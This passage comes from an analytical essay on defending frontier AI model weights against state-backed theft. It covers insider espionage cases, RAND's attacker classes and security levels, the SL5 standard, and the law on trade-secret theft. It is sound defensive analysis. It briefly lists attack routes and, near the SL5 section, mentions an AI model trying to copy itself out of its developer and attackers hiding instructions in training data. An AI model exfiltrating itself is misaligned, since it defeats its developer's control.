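The CIA also used the Soviet lists to supply secretly altered goods, such as faulty computer chips and turbines. Like a phone lock, this lowers *V*, but it does so even for a thief who never sells anything. Weiss considered the plan safe even if Moscow found out, since the KGB would then have to doubt everything it had stolen. He calls it a great success, but he had proposed it himself, and there is little independent evidence of how much damage it did.

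### Why insiders help

The espionage view is weakest at explaining the people a state recruits. An employee who copies files for a foreign intelligence service lives within reach of the police and has a career to lose. Becker's model applies fully to that employee, even if it doesn't apply to the officer who recruited them.

Money clearly matters to some insiders. William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft in California, was short of money when he began selling documents to Polish intelligence in 1978. The Poles paid him somewhat more than $100,000 for documents that American analysts estimated saved the Soviet Union tens of millions of roubles and about five years of work. The price of a secret, then, depends much less on its value than on what the insider will accept. An AI company that pays its staff extremely well is still at risk, because it may employ somebody with debts.

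In a more recent case, the state wanted personal data. The Hindu's *Ex-Twitter employees spied for Saudi Arabia, alleges U.S* describes the charges US prosecutors brought in 2019 against two former Twitter employees for passing users' details to Saudi officials. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, allegedly received more than $300,000 and a $35,000 watch, according to RTV Slovenija's *ZDA nekdanja zaposlena pri Twitterju obtožujejo vohunjenja za Savdsko Arabijo*. A jury convicted him in 2022. There was no information about any payment to the other, Ali Alzabarah, who left the United States with his family in December 2015, soon after Twitter confronted him. Unlike a fence, a state can offer an insider a country to live in where the police won't pursue them. That lowers *p*, but only for people willing to move there.

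Other insiders act out of conviction or resentment. Weiss says that Vetrov volunteered for ideological reasons. Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, mentions that a Frenchman with ties to counter-espionage had once helped Vetrov hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris, so gratitude or obligation may have played a part. A pay rise wouldn't have stopped a man with such motives, but better checks on who copied what might have, because even a thief with a grievance usually hopes to avoid being caught.

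### Services, firms and freelancers

People use "theft by a state" to describe three different arrangements. In one, an intelligence service steals for its own government. In another, a company steals for itself and its government tolerates it. In the third, freelancers steal and hope that a state will pay them afterwards. How well Becker's terms apply differs in each case.

| Who steals | Gain | Punishment | Need for a buyer |
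|---|---|---|---|
| A state service, for itself | Strategic, with no market price | Almost none at home; expulsion or prison abroad | None |
| A firm, with state tolerance | Profit, which depends on market prices | Little at home; fines, sanctions and lost sales abroad | None, if it uses the goods itself |
| A freelancer, in the hope of a state buyer | Whatever the state will pay | The full legal penalty, unless the thief escapes to a safe country | Yes, and the buyer may say no |

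A firm that steals is still trying to make money. In 2018 a US jury convicted Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, of stealing control software from AMSC, its American supplier. Sinovel had won over an unhappy engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary with a contract worth well over $1 million. It is unclear whether anyone in the Chinese government approved, but the motive was commercial, since a company that has the software no longer has to pay the supplier. If an AI company stole a rival's weights, its gain would likewise depend on what customers pay for AI. Falling prices would make the theft less attractive, and so would the risk of losing foreign customers. Diplomats also built the 2015 agreement between the United States and China around the distinction between commercial theft and ordinary spying.

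A freelancer is in a much worse position than either. In 2020 Jonathan Toebbe, an engineer with the US Navy, sent secret documents about submarine reactors to a foreign government and offered to sell it more. That government passed them to the FBI, whose agents posed as the buyer, paid him $100,000 in cryptocurrency and arrested him. He got more than 19 years in prison. Anyone who offers stolen weights to a foreign embassy runs the same risk and also has to prove that the file is genuine. Police can make sellers more doubtful with little effort by posing as buyers, though a state could remove those doubts by becoming known for paying promptly.

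Real cases don't always fit one row of the table. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied his employer's AI secrets while setting up a company in China, resembled both the firm and the freelancer. Some insiders may have been promised nothing but expect a good job or public funding when they return home. In that case the reward is real, but no intelligence service ordered the theft, so investigators won't find an order.

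### State interest in AI laboratories

Most public evidence of state interest in AI laboratories concerns people. The most detailed case is that of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in a conference room.

Prosecutors say that Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, exchanged messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), he allegedly answered that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Prosecutors also say that a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's family to fly out of the country after his arrest. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report,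 adds that he allegedly used an OpenAI tool to search for details of OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

The recordings are better evidence of eavesdropping than of espionage. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reported that investigators had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September 2026, many of which may contain trade secrets. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer and say the government has no proof he worked for Saudi intelligence. The judge questioned whether he should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge, and Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, reported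 his release in late November. Even if all the prosecutors' factual claims are true, they don't establish whether a state commissioned the recordings or Alfozan made them hoping to be useful to one.

The alleged remark about stock also shows that unvested shares can have opposing effects. They add to *f*, because an employee who gets fired loses them, but they also give a disloyal employee a reason to stay at the company longer.

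AI companies have responded by hiring people from US intelligence. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report of November 2026, which said that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Meta reportedly keeps its most advanced AI group in a building that other employees can't enter. The newspaper attributed its account to an unnamed person familiar with each company's plans.

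Other appointments are public. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025 whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA. Google and OpenAI were already checking staff and applicants more strictly in June 2024 for fear of Chinese espionage, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2024), a Russian summary of another Financial Times report that also relied on unnamed sources.

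Some of the most prominent warnings come from people who profit from them. The chief executive of Strider, which sells protection against spies, told the Financial Times that spies now target big technology companies the way they target countries. Alex Karp, who called Chinese spying on American technology companies a huge problem in the 2024 report, runs Palantir, a defence contractor. They may be right, and they probably see more attempts than most people do, but they would have reason to say the same if the threat were smaller. The Financial Times report on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic is more specific, but it relies on two unnamed people, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted that Reuters could not verify it.

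Anthropic's filing with the US financial regulator, before its shares went on sale in November 2026, deserves more weight. The company wrote in it that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. The applications had already happened, unlike many of the dangers companies list in such documents, and investors can sue if the statement is false. The passage that Constantin quotes doesn't say who the applicants were. North Korea has placed many remote workers in American technology companies under false names, mainly to collect their salaries. If it sent some of Anthropic's applicants, it may have wanted money more than weights, and the economic view would explain its behaviour quite well.

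## The protection view: build defences to the attacker's level

Supporters of the protection view want developers to focus on preventing theft, because a developer can't get stolen weights back and may never learn whom to punish. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail.

In the espionage view's formula, *qV* > *c*, a developer has little control over *V*, the model's value to the state. Better security lowers *q*, the chance of success, and raises *c*, the cost of trying. Small improvements don't help much against a thief who can keep trying. Halving a 1 per cent chance per attempt lowers the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts only from 63 to 39 per cent. To lower it to about 1 per cent, the developer would have to cut the chance per attempt a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent. Supporters of the protection view therefore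 want a developer to decide which attackers it has to stop and then build all its defences to that level.

### Attackers and their routes to the weights

Most people who discuss these levels use the terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. The team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They also searched for real attacks that had used each possible route to a model's weights. They listed a route if they found such an attack, if most of the experts who commented expected one, or if several experts told them of secret cases.

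The experts then helped to score how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. RAND calls these classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines them by the resources behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion report, reproduce the definitions:

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with |
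|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | Leading state service, standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and access to communications networks |
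| OC5 | Top state service, top-priority operation | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The same country can run operations in two of these classes. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. A developer may therefore face OC4 operations while it is one of many targets, and an OC5 operation once a government decides that it urgently needs the developer's model.

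The budgets can also make an attack look more expensive than it is. RAND points out that a state has usually already paid for its hackers and tools and can reuse them, so one more operation costs it much less than the full budget. The *c* in the formula is only that extra cost.

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or routes that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing existing credentials such as passwords, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it altogether. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation. The other four are nontrivial access to data or networks, including eavesdropping; unauthorised physical access; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. Physical access is the largest group, with seven vectors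 that range from planting a small device to a military takeover. Some attacks are very cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give its owner full remote control of a device.

Strong protection against one group does not protect against the others. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of success through each of the nine groups. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 per cent. If the developer spends its whole budget on closing one group completely, the figure falls only to 34 per cent. This is why RAND's levels consist of long lists of measures, many of them routine.

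The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and attackers up to OC3. They disagreed much more about spies, suppliers, break-ins and the two classes of state operation, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers who worry governments most. RAND suspects the scores understate the threat. National security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

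That secrecy complicates the protection view too, because a developer that sees no theft can't easily tell whether its defences work. As a partial solution, RAND recommends hiring people to attack the system and, from the fourth level, having them try to get weights out. These testers can expose weaknesses, but they can't show that a state with a thousand people and secret tools would fail.

### The five security levels

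RAND matches each attacker class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A measure enters at the lowest level where the attackers could realistically use the route it blocks. For eight of the 38 vectors, that point comes only with OC4 or OC5, so a company that has prepared for criminals may never have thought about them. The levels are cumulative:

| Level | What it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
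| SL1 | Amateurs | Extra login checks, access records, regular software updates, and the standard protections of a cloud provider |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists | Weights only on servers, encryption whenever they move, tracking of every copy, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A central weight store, access only through software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people, monitoring for insider threats, checks on suppliers |
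| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, occasional integrity tests of staff, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top state services | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, mathematically verified hardware, very few permitted suppliers, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material |

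RAND considers SL1 to SL4 "likely" to stop the attackers they are designed for, but says only that one could plausibly claim this for SL5, the highest level. A company at SL2 has no particular defence against its own employees, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25 per cent with two layers, about 6 per cent with four and 0.4 per cent with eight. The gain disappears if a single weakness, such as a stolen administrator's password, opens every layer.

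In June 2024 SecurityWeek reported RAND's estimate that the hardest security measures might take five years. Its examples were hardware that decrypts weights for use without letting them out, and isolated networks for training and research. The estimate can't be very precise because engineers still have to invent these measures.

The experts disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Building SL5 wastes a great deal of money if the first group is right, and fails against the operations it is meant to stop if the second is right. RAND chose a middle position, which is reasonable for a survey of experts but doesn't show who is right.

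### How the main measures work

The simplest measure is to keep the weights in fewer places. A company can't closely monitor copies that researchers keep on machines nobody has listed. RAND's SL2 therefore restricts weights to servers with access controls and monitoring, and SL3 centralises their management.

Few people who work with a model need to read the file containing its weights. A researcher can send the model questions or adjust its behaviour through a program that offers those functions but no way to copy the weights. The program should be short, because every extra line may contain a mistake that an attacker can use. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them fell to a few dozen or fewer. Others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable. A well-designed program makes this disagreement less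 important, because it lets hundreds of people use the model without giving them the ability to copy it.

An egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a system in a given time, takes advantage of the size of the weights. The shortest time in which a thief can move them through the capped connection is

time = size of the file ÷ permitted rate

Under an egress limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to copy a terabyte of weights, by which time the model is probably outdated. A gigabyte holds about 300,000 pages of plain text, which may be enough for a research group that uses the model internally. But a service that sends one page a day to each of 100 million users needs about 300 gigabytes a day, and a thief who could use that whole allowance would copy the terabyte in less than four days. This helps to explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about these limits.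 Some called them incredibly useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them both ineffective and very disruptive.

At SL4 the cap has to be in the hardware, because an attacker who controls the computer can change a limit set in software.

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while a model is running. Normally, whoever controls a server can read everything in its memory. With confidential computing, the owner sends encrypted weights to the server. The server's chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key built in at the factory. The owner checks the fingerprint against a list of approved programs and sends the decryption key only if it matches. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area, where even the cloud company's administrators can't read them.

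RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although in mid-2024 they thought it wasn't ready for everyday use. It can't protect the weights if an approved program has a flaw that leaks them, and the owner has to trust the chip's maker. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) found gaps in the commercial products too. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection of memory still depends on the server's main processor, and chip makers don't promise protection against an attacker who can physically tamper with the hardware. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data.

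Some experts want a tamper-proof module built to hold model weights. The agenda that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026 ranks such a module eighth in importance. RAND had already suggested adapting the hardware security modules that banks use to guard their secret keys. These modules use a key on request but never release it, and a module for weights would likewise take in a question and release only the answer. A module for weights is much harder to build, because a secret key takes up a few hundred bytes at most, while a frontier model may take up a terabyte and needs some of the fastest chips to run.

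The six projects that the same experts rated most cost-effective included plans for responding to incidents and specifications for outside security tests, but not the module or confidential computing. A developer with a limited budget might reasonably start with the cheaper projects, but they won't secure the weights while a model is running.

Technical barriers do little to stop an employee who has permission to cross them. Developers can vet staff before hiring them, watch for unusual behaviour and require two people to approve any sensitive operation. Requiring two people is probably the most useful measure against a recruit like William Bell, the indebted radar engineer who sold documents to Polish intelligence. A spy service would have to recruit a second employee too, and anyone it approached might report it.

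Suppliers can also let an attacker in, knowingly or not. At SL3, developers monitor everything they buy, including air conditioners. At SL5, RAND wants hardware and software to come only from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable source. Most developers depend on one or two chip makers, so this is a severe restriction.

The most drastic measure is to cut the network off from the outside world. This rules out most attacks over the internet, though attackers have broken into isolated networks before, and RAND lists this among its 38 attack vectors. Isolation also prevents developers from serving customers in the usual way. RAND therefore exempts the copies of a model that answer customers' questions from complete isolation at SL5, and says that developers need more research before they can protect those copies to the same level.

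### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, has begun to turn RAND's top security level into requirements. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force's participants include decision-makers at AI laboratories, national security leaders and chip providers. The first draft of its standard, dated March 2026, acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though contributors do not necessarily endorse every requirement.

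Thiergart and colleagues partly avoid the problem of serving customers by designing for a laboratory whose AI does most of its research. Such a laboratory might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could cut that model off from the internet. Its isolated network would cover development, training and internal use. If the most valuable models remain the ones that the public uses every day, this design will not protect the copies that serve customers.

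Inside the isolated network, the standard calls for smaller areas named weight enclaves. Only machines in an enclave can work directly with the weights, and each enclave has to fit in a single facility. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights in even if the other defences fail. People have to carry anything larger than the limit out by hand on encrypted storage devices.

Programs have to pass tests and carry a digital signature before they can run in an enclave, so researchers can't just type in code and run it there. They can still experiment with unapproved code in confined machines elsewhere on the isolated network. This should make research easier, since most experiments produce code that nobody has time to review line by line.

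The rules for buildings come from American standards for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete enclosure, ideally without windows, and shielding must block the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off by accident. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that existing data centre standards rarely require enough protection against such signals outside classified sites. The entrances have two sets of interlocking doors to stop anyone following a colleague in. Two people with the highest of the standard's five staff clearances must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort.

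The draft covers only requirements that take years to prepare, such as construction, chip design and staff vetting, and it leaves three large questions open:

- Private vetting may not be good enough. A company can interview applicants and check their references, but it may need the government's help to find out whether someone works for a foreign intelligence service.
- Developers may be unable to detect hostile material in the data they bring in. An attacker can hide instructions or misleading examples in text, code or images, and Thiergart and colleagues say that the best current defences don't stop a sophisticated one.
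- Encrypted long-distance links between facilities may not be safe from a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Developers might then be unable to train one model across several sites, because they would have to carry the intermediate results between them by hand.

Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat. Many of the defences against spies should work against it too, but the draft contains no measures specifically for that case.

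### Guarding know-how

A thief who can't get the weights may still learn how the developer produced them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include ways to train a model, improve it after training and run it more efficiently. Better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learns them can apply them to successive models, given enough chips and engineers.

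Know-how is harder to guard than a file because it is small and spread out. Researchers have it in their heads, code, messages and slides. An egress limit that would make a terabyte take 1,000 days to transfer would let a 300-word description of a training method through in about a fifth of a second. A thief may not need the network at all, because some ideas can be explained in a conversation at a party.

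Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors, six of them new to the framework. The new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation and learning them from former staff. The experts worried most about people. Even an amateur can obtain a company's important ideas when an employee talks too freely or leaves a password exposed.

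The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing people and systems into groups that each know only what they need. It becomes stricter over five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same attacker classes. Each adds to the protection that weights need at the corresponding level:

| Level | Main additions for know-how |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private test versions of AI models, better detection of intruders on important devices |
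| ISL2 | Sharing of sensitive research only within the teams that need it, encrypted devices, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with their own access lists, labels on documents, no personal devices for research, monitoring of unusual staff behaviour |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, shielded and soundproof rooms, strict rules on foreign travel, reports on personal relationships |
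| ISL5 | No one working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, no remote work, government-style clearances, living quarters on site |

The first two levels cost little, and many developers may already have most of the measures in place. The last two would change what it is like to work at an AI company. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, which compartments are designed to prevent. Staff who can't travel, publish freely or go home may also leave for a rival and take what they know with them.

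Experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof and shielded rooms were worth the money, but most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential for defending against states. The intelligence experts may know of attacks that the others have never seen, but they may also overestimate how common such attacks are because they have spent their careers on them. Neither group disputed that the strictest measures would be expensive, but they disagreed about which secrets were worth protecting this way, which depends partly on how soon a competitor would discover them anyway.

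### The need for government help

RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues also expect that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers to vet their staff properly. A company can't search secret files on foreign agents, and it can't learn about a state's newest methods of attack unless an agency that has seen them warns it.

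Governments have begun some of the groundwork. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes it as a response to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft analyses threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations, but a finished SL5 facility is still a long way off.

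Government help has a drawback, because the agencies best able to protect a model from foreign states are also the best placed to take it. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, but it warns that weights will be much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services operate against targets at home.

Supporters of an early start argue that a developer can't put this kind of security in place quickly in an emergency. Chip makers settle their designs years before a product goes on sale, and a secure building takes years to plan and build. The SL5 Task Force therefore wants companies to prepare enough that by 2028 or 2029 they could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, without imposing every restriction now. If the hardest measures take five years, as RAND estimated in 2024, a developer had to start that year to have them ready in 2029.

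Starting early has some value even if SL5 turns out to be unattainable. A developer at SL3, roughly where the Financial Times' sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic, would still make theft harder for many state operations by adding hardware limits and confidential computing. The risk is that models and chips change quickly, so a company could end up with an expensive shielded building that no longer suits its machines.

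Waiting is also risky, because attackers are improving. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5 and warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. RAND classifies attackers partly by how many skilled people an operation can use. If AI agents can do the work of ten professionals, a single criminal who would have belonged to OC2 in 2024 could have capabilities closer to OC3, and a developer whose defences stayed the same would be less safe.

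## The punishment view: make theft costly for the thief and the state behind it

Supporters of punishment assume, as supporters of protection mostly admit, that a determined state will sometimes get in. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* argues that a major intelligence agency, given time and effort, will probably penetrate most defences, but that a threat of punishment combined with good defences can still affect its calculations. On this view, thieves and their sponsors should expect to be punished for stealing weights even when they succeed.

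### Punishment and denial

The distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment goes back to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, whose *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) tried to bring threats and defences into a single theory. The protection view relies on deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment instead discourages an attack by threatening the attacker with penalties afterwards.

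In the nuclear age, "deterrence" came to mean mainly punishment, because no country could defend itself effectively against a nuclear attack. According to Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, early writers on cyberattacks stressed defence instead, because a victim often didn't know whom to punish. Nye thinks they stressed it too much. He also warns against comparing cyberattacks with nuclear attacks, because governments try to prevent every nuclear attack but deter hacking only imperfectly, as they do crime.

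Punishment adds a term to the espionage view's formula. A state now attempts a theft only if

qV > c + rS

where *r* is the chance that an attempt leads to a penalty and *S* is what the penalty costs the state. Suppose, as before, that a model is worth $500 million to a state and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. If an attempt costs $1 million, the state gains $4 million on average. If one attempt in 50 leads to a penalty, the penalty has to cost more than $200 million to make the attempt a bad bet. If the developer also halves the chance of success, $75 million is enough, so the two kinds of deterrence help each other.

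Punishment also makes repeated attempts more expensive. Under these assumptions, a state that makes 100 attempts has an 87 per cent chance of at least one penalty, whereas without punishment each failure costs it only another $1 million. But if the state values the model at $50 billion, the penalty has to be almost $25 billion to deter it, and the state may not believe that anyone would impose a penalty that large for copying a file.

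### The conditions for a threat to work

The victim first has to know who did it. The US Justice Department attributed the theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase to a criminal gang, after many people had suspected Russia. But Nye argues that attribution is a matter of degree, and that the proof required depends on the audience. A government considering retaliation wants high confidence, but it can use informants and intercepted messages as well as traces on the network. The attacker knows what it did but can't be sure how much the victim knows. The public may want evidence that would expose a source. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, many technical experts doubted the American account until a leak suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks.

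A victim can penalize an attacker without identifying them by publishing the attacker's code, so that everyone can fix the flaws it relies on. This hurts the attacker most if nobody else knew about those flaws, and it raises *c* for later operations.

The threat also has to be credible. Nye cites a ladder of responses that runs from diplomatic and economic measures through cyberattacks to physical and nuclear force. Threats to use the lower steps are easy to believe, but those steps may not hurt enough to deter theft. Sanctions also cost the country that imposes them, and companies that sell to the thief's country will lobby against them. Trade can still restrain a thief that has a lot to lose. Nye calls this entanglement and thinks it matters for China but much less for North Korea, which has little trade to protect.

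Proportion is partly a legal matter. International law has no clear general ban on peacetime spying. A state may respond to spying with lawful but unfriendly acts, such as expelling diplomats, but a response that would normally be illegal is harder to justify. A government that treats every theft as an act of war would also have trouble defending its own spying.

The last condition is assurance. E-International Relations, an academic website, describes deterrence as a threat combined with an offer, at least implied, of something better if the opponent holds back. A state that expects the same sanctions and chip restrictions whether or not it steals has no reason to stop. A developer could offer paid access to its model in return for restraint, but that wouldn't satisfy a government that wants to run the model in secret.

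Some scholars doubt that deterrence is the right approach. Harknett and Nye debated the question in *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?* (2017). In other work with Michael Fischerkeller, Richard Harknett argues that rival states are in constant contact through their networks, so intrusion is an everyday activity that threats can't deter the way they deter invasion. He favors disrupting attackers continuously instead. Theft of weights is a partial exception, because it is a rare and serious act that a government could single out and penalize.

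### Copying and the law of theft

Most theft law is written for cases where the owner loses something. In England, a person commits theft only if they intend to deprive the owner of property permanently. Someone who copies a file deprives nobody of it, and English courts don't treat information as property that a thief can take.

In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student at Liverpool University got hold of the proof of an exam paper, intending to read it and return it. Since he hadn't meant to keep the paper, prosecutors charged him with stealing the information on it. The court held that confidential information was not property under the Theft Act.

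American courts had similar trouble applying a federal law against moving stolen goods between states. Paul Dowling had shipped bootleg Elvis Presley records around the country. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985) the Supreme Court overturned his convictions under that law because someone who infringes a copyright does not take control of it or wholly deprive the owner of its use.

The case closest to model weights is *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). On his last day at Goldman Sachs, Sergey Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of the bank's high-speed trading code to a server in Germany. A federal appeals court overturned his conviction for moving stolen goods because the code was intangible and so wasn't "goods". It also overturned his conviction for trade-secret theft, because the law at the time covered only products made for sale or already on the market, and Goldman meant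 to keep its trading system to itself. A year later the same court upheld the conviction of Samarth Agrawal, who had taken another bank's trading code home on paper, which did count as goods under the stolen-goods law.

Congress amended the trade-secret law before the end of 2012, and it now covers secrets related to any product or service that a company uses, or intends to use, in interstate or foreign commerce. A developer that sells access to a model but not the model itself should therefore qualify. New York prosecutors charged Aleynikov again under a state law against copying secret scientific material, and in 2018 the state's highest court upheld his conviction, reasoning that a copy on a hard drive has a physical form.

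Britain's National Security Act 2023 made it a crime to obtain, copy or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power without permission, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. England still has no general offence of trade-secret theft, so prosecutors who can't prove a foreign link have to rely on fraud or computer-crime law.

### What American authorities must prove

The main American statute is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. It expressly covers copying, downloading and sending a trade secret, so prosecutors do not have to show that the owner lost the original. They must show that the information was valuable because it was secret, and that the owner had taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A theft is therefore harder to prosecute if the developer's security was careless.

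| Law | What the government has to show | Maximum penalty for a person | Likely weakness when the loot is weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Espionage Act, section 1831 | Knowing theft or copying of a trade secret, with the intention or knowledge that it will benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine | Proof of the foreign link may depend on secret sources |
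| Economic Espionage Act, section 1832 | A trade secret linked to commerce, intended economic benefit to someone other than the owner, and intended or known harm to the owner | 10 years in prison | Someone who publishes weights out of conviction can deny an economic motive |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access without permission, through which the intruder obtained information | Typically 5 years in prison for a first offence committed for gain | It may not reach an insider with permission to open the file |
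| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Significant theft of American trade secrets that seriously threatens the country's security or economy; no trial | Frozen assets and a ban on entering the United States | A spy with no foreign property loses little |

Section 1831 suits theft by a state because it doesn't require a link to commerce, and the benefit to the foreign government can be strategic as well as economic. If prosecutors can prove the theft but not the foreign sponsor, they can fall back on section 1832.

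The weakness of computer-crime law comes from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a police database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, an engineer who is allowed to open the weights might not break this law by copying them for a spy. A program that lets staff use a model without opening the file therefore has a legal benefit too, since anyone who gets round it has clearly exceeded their permission. The law fits stolen access keys better, because an outsider who uses one never had permission.

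Sanctions need the least proof, because officials can act on secret evidence that they couldn't show a jury. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, also covers foreigners who knowingly benefit from someone else's theft. A foreign company that knowingly builds its products on stolen weights can therefore be sanctioned even if a spy service stole them. The president must sanction those the government identifies, but may waive the sanctions in the national interest.

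### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, so for a while anyone who took such weights out of the United States also risked an export charge. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that the bureau believed no existing model met. Closed models less powerful than the best published one were exempt. Exporting the weights of the rest anywhere required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse for countries outside a favoured list.

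The control mainly concerned owners who wanted to move their own weights abroad, for example to a foreign data centre. Prosecutors could also use it to charge a thief with unlicensed export without proving that the weights were a trade secret. They would still have had to prove that the thief broke the rules wilfully, but the maximum sentence was 20 years, five more than for economic espionage.

Prosecutors never had much chance to try it, because in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the US Congress's audit office, found that the rule remained legally in effect after that announcement. The department formally rescinded it in a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*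 (2026), the new rule removes the control on weights and concentrates on chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know the data centre gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of remote computing power. That could still hinder a thief who wants to rent chips to run stolen weights.

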